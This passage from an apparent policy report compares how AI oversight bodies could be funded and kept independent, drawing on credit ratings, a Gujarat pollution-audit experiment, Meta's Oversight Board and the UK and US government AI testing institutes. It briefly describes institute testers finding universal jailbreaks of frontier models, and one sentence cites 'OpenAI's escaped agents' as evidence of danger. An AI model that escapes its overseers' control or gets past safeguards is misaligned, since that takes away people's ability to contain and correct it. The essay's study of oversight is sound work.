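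The effect was small. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. That cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. This is a much smaller distortion than a triple-A rating on a security that becomes junk in 16 months. Bargaining power probably explains the difference. An ordinary company issues bonds now and then, whereas a few investment banks brought the agencies one mortgage deal after another, and losing one of those banks would have been very costly. A frontier AI evaluator would also have a few very large customers, so the mortgage market is probably the closer comparison.

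A later study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, supports the same conclusion. It compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

However, investors don't always want accurate ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but face rules that make low-rated bonds expensive to hold, so a generous rating suits them. An AI oversight body with no industry money could have the same problem, because a government that wants its country's laboratories to win, or a business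 that needs a certificate before it can install a model, might also prefer an easy test.

### What the reforms left alone

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay up front. The agreement was aimed at issuers' shopping for favorable ratings. An agency would no longer lose its whole fee by giving an unwelcome rating, though the issuer could still take its next deal to another agency.

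The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricts the other services that an agency may sell to the companies it rates. The Senate had also voted to have a board assign agencies to new securities, but the final law ordered a study of the idea instead. The Act did little about the basic conflict of interest, Insurance Journal (2011) reported, and issuers went on choosing and paying their raters. Companies also still choose their auditors, despite reforms after the Enron scandal. A 2002 law created a private nonprofit to oversee auditors, but Congress didn't adopt the compulsory rotation that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended.

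The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model, arguing that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, including government-sponsored ratings. The paper notes that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage products that did so badly. This shows that the agencies put securities in roughly the right order, but not that they set the levels correctly, since an agency that rated everything two steps too high would produce the same order. The level matters more for an AI safety test, because knowing that one model is safer than another isn't much use if neither is safe enough to release.

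### The experiment in Gujarat

Four economists ran a controlled experiment on who pays pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which nobody has done for credit-rating agencies. In 1995 farmers there sued the state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the state's High Court ordered yearly audits of heavily polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator.

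Everyone involved thought the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no auditor could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (then roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

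Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that began in 2009 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half the plants under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
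- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated an error for each pollutant:

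error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of repeat readings

They averaged the errors for water pollutants and for air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings exactly matched those from the repeat visits scored zero.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning those auditors. The results for airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, show how the auditors had been cheating. This table gives the share of readings that fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

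| | Auditor's report | Repeat visit |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the repeat visits found that 59% did. Many auditors had apparently invented readings that were within the limit but not suspiciously low. They did this for some clean plants too, presumably because it was cheaper than taking a measurement.

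Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table suggests.

Several auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants it was assigned than at the plants that hired it. This difference is hard to attribute to a few dishonest auditors or to the new rules attracting better ones. It also suggests that codes of ethics and licensing exams would have done little.

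### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that ran the trial, reports a 28% reduction.

Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few plants that were extremely dirty under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give decent reasons to think those readings were real.

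The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and usually remained over the limit. Those plants had the most reason to cut pollution because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. When the regulator found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so honest audits gave them little reason to cut pollution. An AI company would likewise have little reason to worry about an honest evaluator's report if nobody acted on it.

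The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, against benefits that the researchers very tentatively put at $7,300.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The four changes were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test each separately, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Both Rosenbacke and colleagues and Anthropic have suggested a pooled fund for AI evaluators. The experiment is evidence for a pooled fund combined with random assignment, repeat checks and bonuses for accuracy, not for a pooled fund alone.

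Two comparisons give some clues about the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been drifting down, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules if one of their readings at such a plant had recently been repeated as a check. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that checking auditors' work matters.

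The researchers also argue that each change would have been weak alone. With higher pay and no repeat visits, an auditor could keep the extra money and still make up readings. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would weigh the risk of a repeat visit against the business that a reputation for leniency brings in. An assigned auditor who was paid too little would still skip measurements. I find this reasoning convincing, though the trial did not test it.

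Gujarat adopted the easier half of the reform. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie found that by 2019 the regulator still hadn't introduced repeat on-site checks. Officials gave no reason, and 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and ban those with ties to the company being audited, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their auditors, and leave fees to later guidelines.

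Repeat checks would be harder in AI because two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about how much a model helps with a biological weapon, whereas two chemists with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. Docking an evaluator's pay for such a disagreement would be unfair. An AI body could start with questions that have definite answers, such as whether an evaluator ran every test it reported and whether a second team gets the same score from the same test on the same version of the model.

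Random assignment also needs enough assessors. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the trial, far more than the number of groups that can test a frontier model in depth. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when assessors need time to learn a client's business, which seems right for AI. A two- or three-year assignment that the company can't end early would keep most of the benefit of random assignment.

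### Six ways to fund an AI body

| Source of money | Who could use it as leverage | What the body loses if a company walks out | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gifts | Every large donor | That donor's whole share | A donor can punish a finding at once |
| Membership dues | Large members | Its dues, unless the law makes it pay | Members push for a cheap regulator |
| Levy set by law | The legislature and any agency that approves the budget | Nothing | It needs a statute |
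| Central pool with assigned assessors | Whoever runs the pool | Its contribution, unless the law makes it pay | There may be too few assessors |
| Endowment | The donors, until they have paid | Nothing | It needs a very large sum at the start |
| Taxes | The government of the day | Nothing | Budgets are often annual, and public pay is low |

Thomas's proposal for an AI self-regulator puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at $1 million a year. If the body had 200 staff at that rate, its payroll would be $200 million a year, before any spending on computing. The staff number is illustrative, and not everyone would be an engineer.

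Suppose three companies each volunteer a third of that, or about $67 million. If one leaves because it dislikes a finding, the body has $133 million left and must either dismiss 67 people or ask the other two companies for more, which would give them more leverage too. A company may not even need to leave to influence what the body publishes, because the staff can foresee these consequences.

Thomas would instead charge the companies that provide computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. If a laboratory fell out with the body, it would still buy computing power and its supplier would still pay the levy, so the body would lose no funding. The rate could be low, since a 0.2% levy on $100 billion of computing sales would raise the whole $200 million.

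Thomas would write minimum and maximum levy rates into the statute. The minimum matters more for independence, because the supervising agency would approve the body's budget and could otherwise cut it severely after an unwelcome finding. He doesn't explain how the levy would treat a laboratory that runs its own data centres. This gap needs to be addressed, since the largest developers could otherwise avoid the levy while a hospital that rents a few servers would have to pay it. Google sells computing and builds frontier models, so it would help fund its own overseer but could not legally stop paying. Drug companies' fees to the FDA work in much the same way.

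An endowment would protect the body even from the legislature. At a spending rate of 4% a year, however, an annual budget of $200 million would require an endowment of $5 billion, and the donors might expect to choose the first trustees. If AI companies gave their own shares, the body would lose money whenever it published something that lowered their price.

A levy determines where the money comes from, but not who chooses the evaluator. If laboratories could spend levy money on any evaluator they liked, they could shop for a lenient one, as banks did with credit ratings before 2008. The levy would therefore need to come with assigned evaluators and repeat checks of their work.

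The planned Standards Authority can't impose a levy, but its founders could give it part of the same protection through the multi-year commitments that Nguyen and colleagues recommend. They could pay three years' funding in advance, $600 million in this example, into an account that they can't draw on. If a founder left in the first year, the Authority's funding wouldn't fall until the fourth. The pressure would return as the money ran down, so the founders would have to renew the funding well before it ran out, ideally by a year or more, while the Authority could still risk displeasing them.

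## Meta's Oversight Board

In 2019 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced $130 million in upfront funding for a trust that pays for the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who can overrule Meta's decisions about individual posts. Meta can't take the money back or dismiss a member over a ruling. But it still controls the board's remit and much of the information the board receives, and it has promised funding only through 2028.

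### Who controls what

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the board in 2018. By then the company had faced a scandal over users' personal data, and its failure to deal with hate speech had contributed to atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The board chose its first cases in October 2020. It had 20 members in July 2026, according to the Oversight Board (2026).

The trust owns a company that employs the staff and signs contracts with the members. Meta picks the trustees, who include a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School. Under the board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta chose the first co-chairs and then chose the other original members jointly with them. The board now selects new members, and the trustees confirm them. Members serve three-year terms, for at most nine years, and their pay can't depend on how they decide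 cases.

The Oversight Board (2025) sets out most of the other powers in its bylaws:

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| What users can appeal about | Meta, which excludes WhatsApp, private messages and Marketplace listings, among other things |
| Which eligible cases to hear | The board |
| Whether a post stays up | The board, unless its decision could break the law |
| Whether to change a rule that the board criticises | Meta, which must reply in public within 60 days |
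| Whether to hand over extra information | Meta, which can refuse if it thinks the board doesn't reasonably need it |
| How much to give the trust next | Meta |

A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals has 15 days to appeal to the board. A committee of members picks a few cases, and a panel of five decides each one, with at least one member from the region concerned. The whole board sees the draft decision and can send it to a new panel. Meta then has seven days to comply. It also looks for identical posts in a similar context, but Meta itself decides whether it is feasible to apply the ruling to them.

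These rulings bind Meta only because it has promised to follow them. Douek (2024) points out in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that the board has no legal authority of its own. Its power therefore lasts only as long as Meta accepts it.

### The suspension of Donald Trump

Facebook suspended Trump's accounts on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol. Users couldn't appeal to the board about account penalties at the time, so the board received the case only because Facebook referred it two weeks later.

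The board asked 46 questions. The company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether the design of Facebook's news feed had made Trump's posts more visible.

On 5 May the Oversight Board ruled that Facebook had been right to restrict Trump, who had praised people while they were rioting. But it found that an "indefinite" suspension broke the company's own rules, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. In June the company set the suspension at two years, and let Trump back in early 2023.

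Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* describes the ruling as a punt, because it returned the decision to the company that had asked for help. Douek similarly thinks the board has too often avoided a definite answer in its hardest cases. But the board had a reasonable point, because inventing a penalty for Trump would have excused Facebook from writing clear rules before punishing people. The ruling also led Meta to adopt a policy for emergencies in August 2022, as the board had recommended.

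### How often the board overrules Meta

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) reports that the board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions in 2024, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Of the 65, 31 were summary decisions, short rulings on cases where Meta reversed its original decision after the board had selected them. At least 48% of the decisions therefore concerned a mistake Meta had admitted. The full share of reversals is higher because the board also overturned Meta in some longer rulings.

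This suggests that Meta could have corrected many of these mistakes itself if it had looked again sooner. It doesn't show how often Meta gets posts wrong in general, since the board looks for difficult and important cases.

A body can handle far more cases if its decisions aren't binding. The Oversight Board's trust helped fund Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms under EU law. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), but the platforms can ignore its decisions.

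Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, told Platformer that the idea that rulings on single posts mean much by themselves had "always been a little bit of a fiction." He thinks they matter when the board uses them to change how Meta treats everyone's posts. That makes the board's recommendations, which Meta can reject, more important than its rulings.

The board had made 317 recommendations by the end of 2024. It reported that 74% were complete, in progress, or things Meta said it already did. A few months later, it wrote in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* that Meta "has implemented 75%" of them. That is a stronger claim, because the 74% included unfinished work and recommendations that may have changed nothing.

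*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives Meta's own count of the recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, which was 326. The board's data team makes a separate assessment and asks Meta for proof that it has carried out each change. That is better than taking the company's word, though the board still relies on Meta for much of the evidence.

Douek objects that the board counted changes without finding out whether they helped anyone. The board has since published more evidence of effects. For example, Meta used to remove more posts for containing the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", than for any other word. After Meta relaxed the rule on the board's advice, the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. The board compared the months before and after the change, so some of the increase could have come from events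 in the Middle East.

### What Meta disclosed under pressure

The best evidence in the board's favour concerns cross-check, a program that gave prominent users' posts extra reviews before Meta removed them. Posts that broke the rules could stay up for days awaiting review, during the period when they spread fastest. The company had not mentioned cross-check when it referred the Trump case to the board. A whistleblower revealed the program later in 2021, and the board publicly complained that the company had not been forthcoming.

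The board then investigated the cross-check program. Meta admitted to the board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement, and the board published an account of how the program worked, with 32 recommendations. Meta later reported a 96% cut in the time it took to resolve 90% of cross-check reviews.

The board got details and reforms that the whistleblower might not have gotten alone. But it can't ask about a program it has never heard of, and it has no right to search Meta's files. An AI oversight body that relied on companies' answers would have the same problem, so it would need its own access to records and a safe way for employees to contact it.

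Meta also now tells users which rule they broke and, where the law allows, which government asked it to remove their post. It might have made some of these changes without the board, but Douek notes that campaigners had sought some of the board's reforms for years without success. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the board's creation, told Platformer that outside groups used to need a contact at Facebook to be heard.

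### The January 2025 changes

In January 2025, Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking program in the United States and loosened the company's hate speech rules. Meta also stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and relied on users to report them, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. Meta had sometimes asked the board for advice on major policies but didn't consult it on these changes.

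The board at first welcomed the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking, but in April it was much more critical. It complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and had published nothing about whether it had checked their effect on human rights, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. The board made 17 recommendations and, in cases decided at the same time, told Meta to remove posts containing racist slurs but let the company leave up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms. The Daily Wire reports that Meta welcomed the decisions that kept posts up and did not address the others.

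The board could decide what happened to those posts, but it could not delay or reverse the new rules. Meta later asked for its advice on extending Community Notes beyond the United States. In this system, users add context to one another's posts. In September 2026 the board warned of risks in Meta's plan to test the system in 16 Latin American countries, according to the German news report *Meta* (2026). Meta had therefore started consulting the board again, but about expanding the new system rather than the decision to drop American fact-checkers.

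Platformer is harder on the board for what it ignored in 2025. Reports that year revealed that Meta's policies had allowed its chatbots to engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. Meta had also internally projected that it would earn $16 billion in 2024 from scams and ads for banned goods. Meta disputes much of this. The board didn't comment. Users can't appeal to it about ads, but its members could still have spoken publicly.

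Carozza agreed that the board could have said more, and thought that acting like a court had held it back. Klonick suspected that pay was the reason, since some members might not want to risk "a very nice paycheck". Both explanations are plausible, but the board has become more outspoken since. *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the board questioned whether Meta's process for banning accounts was fair. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that on 20 October its co-chairs criticised Meta's handling of an Instagram account linked to the anti-Trump "No Kings" protests and of content about Brazil's elections, and that Meta blamed technical glitches. The board made this criticism while its future after 2028 was uncertain, which somewhat weakens Klonick's explanation.

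### Whose trust the board won

When the board began, some critics thought that any dealings with it would legitimize a corrupt company. Douek shows how far opinion has moved since. Newspapers report its decisions much like court rulings, legal databases include them, and United Nations officials and civil liberties groups send it comments. She accepts that the board is meaningfully independent and has won real reforms. But she argues that it gained this respect while avoiding the questions it was set up to answer, so legitimacy is a poor measure of its success. Her argument is close to O'Neill's point about trust and trustworthiness.

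The respect Douek describes comes mainly from journalists, lawyers, academics and campaigners. According to Platformer, most Facebook and Instagram users probably have little or no idea that the board exists. This is a journalist's judgement rather than a survey result, but if it is right, the board can't have done much to raise ordinary users' trust in Meta.

Meta's own interest in the board also seems to have weakened. Klonick recalls that in 2020 Zuckerberg thought the board was both the right thing to do and in his interest, at a time when technology companies felt more vulnerable to American regulators. By 2025 the president was friendlier to him. A company that sets up an overseer partly to avoid regulation has less reason to listen to it once the threat of regulation fades, which is a good argument for a backstop regulator.

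### What the trust protects

Meta added $150 million to the trust in 2022. The board's annual report lists the next contribution, in 2024, as $30 million in total, whereas CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports at least $30 million a year for three years. The lower figure fits better with Tolomia's (2026) *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, which says the board has received over $280 million in total. In May 2026 the board announced a further $13 million, which should keep it running through 2028.

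Meta's contributions are irrevocable, so the board's members could criticise the company in April 2025 without risking the money already in the trust. The trustees also can't remove members for their decisions. The voluntary gifts that support many nonprofits don't come with these protections.

However, the trust protects money only after Meta has paid it in. In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut that year's funding significantly, signalled more cuts, and told members it might stop paying after 2028. Staff expected layoffs. Tolomia cites a report that Meta had handed over only half of the 2028 money. A member who joined the board at the end of 2026 would have a year left in their first term when the promised funding ran out.

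The trust also does little to protect the board's remit. Meta needs the consent of two-thirds of the members to change its commitments in a way that removes one of the board's existing powers. But it can keep new products outside the board's remit by not agreeing to include them. It can also send the board less work, and Platformer's sources said referrals had slowed.

The board would like to advise AI companies too, which could bring in other funders. Some of these companies have privately shown interest, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, but Meta would have to approve changes to the board's legal documents and had not done so by spring 2026. Meta has a legitimate concern, because board members know confidential details about its systems and it competes with these companies. Strict confidentiality rules could address that concern more narrowly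 than a veto.

The founders of an AI body could avoid this problem by letting new companies join without their permission. They should also let someone else choose the trustees. Meta's experience supports Nguyen and colleagues' advice to commit money and access together, because Meta has promised to fund the board through 2028 but hasn't promised to refer a minimum number of cases to it.

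## Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier AI models for their governments, often before the public can use them. Taxpayers fund both, so an AI company can't cut their budgets as Meta can cut the Oversight Board's. But neither institute has a legal right to examine a model, and both work for politicians who also want their country to benefit from AI. In 2026 the White House kept some models off the market and others away from British testers, and it has refused to publish its rules for reviewing models.

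### Origins and new names

Britain set up its institute after the first global AI safety summit in 2023, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security". Cronica Web's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’* reports that the institute would shift its focus from bias and free speech to the most serious risks. Some people thought that agreeing with President Trump about AI might spare Britain in his trade war. The same article puts the institute's budget at £50 million, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly tests powerful models.

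CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and it remains part of the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that Congress has never passed a law establishing it. An administration that dislikes its findings could therefore probably close it without asking Congress.

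The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would give CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years. If a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, each year's funding would pay for 100 engineers and leave nothing for computers. The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The narrower British remit is defensible because a small institute can't study everything, and few other bodies can test whether a model helps with hacking or biological weapons. But Nguyen and colleagues expect the public to distrust an overseer that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. Testing an AI system's hacking skills doesn't help a job applicant whom the system has unfairly rejected.

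### What happens in a test

A test begins when a company agrees to share a model. The British institute's staff measure what the model can do, for example by giving it hacking tasks from apprentice level to expert level, where a human would need up to ten years' experience. They also look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats its safety rules on many subjects. The institute works with the developer to fix weaknesses before the model is in wide use, but the developer decides whether to release it.

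In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of research. Its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But finding a universal jailbreak took several hours on later models, compared with minutes on earlier ones. Models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than 10% two years before, and one model completed an expert-level task for the first time.

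Publishing the number of hours a jailbreak takes is useful to the public because it shows roughly how strong the safeguards are and reveals almost nothing about how to break them. But trends across many models don't help a hospital choose between two of them. The safeguards varied widely in strength, so customers would benefit from knowing which system had the weakest. An institute that needs the developer's consent for its next test has an obvious reason to be tactful about naming that system.

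CAISI also works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company can refuse a test without breaking the law, though refusing may make it look bad.

### The voluntary order and the models that disappeared

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order requires the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies must also design a framework through which a developer can ask whether its unreleased model is capable enough to be covered. A participating developer would give the government access to its model up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump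 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The order says that it doesn't authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights). The administration had little choice. Just Security explains that a compulsory scheme would have needed a new law or an existing statutory power, and the order invoked none.

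Ten days later the Commerce Department used an existing power, export controls, to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Export controls are laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 from everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. The administration lifted the controls, and both models returned on 1 July.

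RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted customers. OpenAI added that such vetting shouldn't become standard long-term practice.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the order had made approval compulsory in practice. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies, without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing system because it is arbitrary and acts after release.

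The administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute about military uses of Claude, so some people suspected a grudge. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as settling whether the administration was singling Anthropic out. The restrictions are fairly good evidence that it wasn't, but they don't show that either decision followed a consistent standard.

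The administration can fairly say that it had to act quickly. Models with strong hacking skills are dangerous, as OpenAI's escaped agents showed in July, and Congress had given the administration no better tool. Two days before the ban, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, though it also suggested that courts review emergency restrictions. The ban made Anthropic's models unavailable for 19 days under a power that Congress didn't design for judging AI safety.

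### Britain loses its access and gets it back

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the British institute access to it, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

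Three weeks later the White House intervened. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from the British until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico's sources. The companies launched the models on 22 September. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had already finished testing that model.

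The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would get its access back. Narayan had lobbied for the change and gave some of the credit to a summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

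The British institute needs the consent of both the company and the American government. A British law compelling companies to submit models for testing would remove the need for the company's consent, but a company might then face a British order to share a model and an American request to withhold it. It could avoid the conflict by not selling the model in Britain. However good its scientists are, the institute can't be fully independent if its work depends on a foreign government's goodwill.

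### Trump v. Slaughter

For 91 years, American law allowed Congress to limit the president's power to dismiss regulators. Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Their termination letters gave only one reason, that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the dismissals were lawful and that the limit on removing commissioners was unconstitutional.

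Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that commissioners use the president's power to carry out the law, and that voters can't hold the president responsible for what commissioners do if the president can't remove them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called the decision "grievously wrong" and said it would let presidents defy the laws they are supposed to carry out. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) adds that the ruling effectively ends the requirement for the FTC to include members of both parties.

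The ruling did not affect CAISI, whose director never had this protection, but it would affect a body Congress created to replace CAISI. Suppose Congress created an AI commission with long terms and the power to block dangerous models, and the commission was about to block one made by a company close to the president. Under the old law, the president would have needed evidence of misconduct to dismiss the commissioners. Now the president could dismiss them before they voted. Because the commissioners would know this, a telephone call might be enough to stop them from blocking the model.

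The same weakness affects the agencies that might supervise or back up a private AI body. The FTC can investigate AI companies without their consent, but the president can now remove any commissioner who wants to investigate. The SEC, which would have supervised the FINRA-style body that the White House considered in July, seems to be in the same position.

Roberts left open a narrow possibility that Congress can still protect the heads of an agency from dismissal if it "exercises no part of the executive power". An institute that only tested models and published the results might qualify if a separate agency under the president's control decided what to ban. It is uncertain whether the courts would agree, and the argument would be weaker if the institute could compel companies to hand over models. The Federal Reserve may also be an exception. In a separate case, the Court voted five to four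 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while the lower courts decide whether Trump can dismiss her.

Roberts has a point about accountability, since someone voters can remove should answer for decisions this important. But an election every four years is a weak check on a decision about a single model, and no check if voters never learn about the decision.

### What the public can see

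The Trump administration sent its draft framework for reviewing models to the frontier laboratories for comment in July, but no draft was public by the end of the month, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The companies under review have therefore helped shape rules that the public can't read.

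National security justifies some secrecy about how to defeat a model's safeguards and about the questions in hacking benchmarks, which foreign governments could use to improve their own hacking tools. Even the exact score at which a model counts as dangerous might be worth withholding, because a developer could aim just below it.

None of this applies to the procedure. The government could publish which models it tested, how long it had, whether the company gave it everything it asked for, which official made the final decision, and, in general terms, what its concerns were. With this information, outsiders could have compared its treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June. Congressional committees and judges with security clearance could check the rest.

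The task force that now leads the administration's AI policy may not be inclined to publish much. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Trump's Super Intelligence Force answers to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 9 October the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, and it has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Yet the accord those developers signed in September is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It isn't clear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

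Britain publishes more, but its government still controls the institute that does the testing. A law could require the institute to publish a summary of every test within a fixed period and let its director, rather than a minister, decide what to leave out. This would also give the institute some protection from companies, because it couldn't agree to keep a test secret in exchange for access.

### OpenAI's blueprint for a stronger CAISI

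OpenAI published its proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June. It would make CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models and require developers to submit them for testing before release. It would also turn several state AI laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own.

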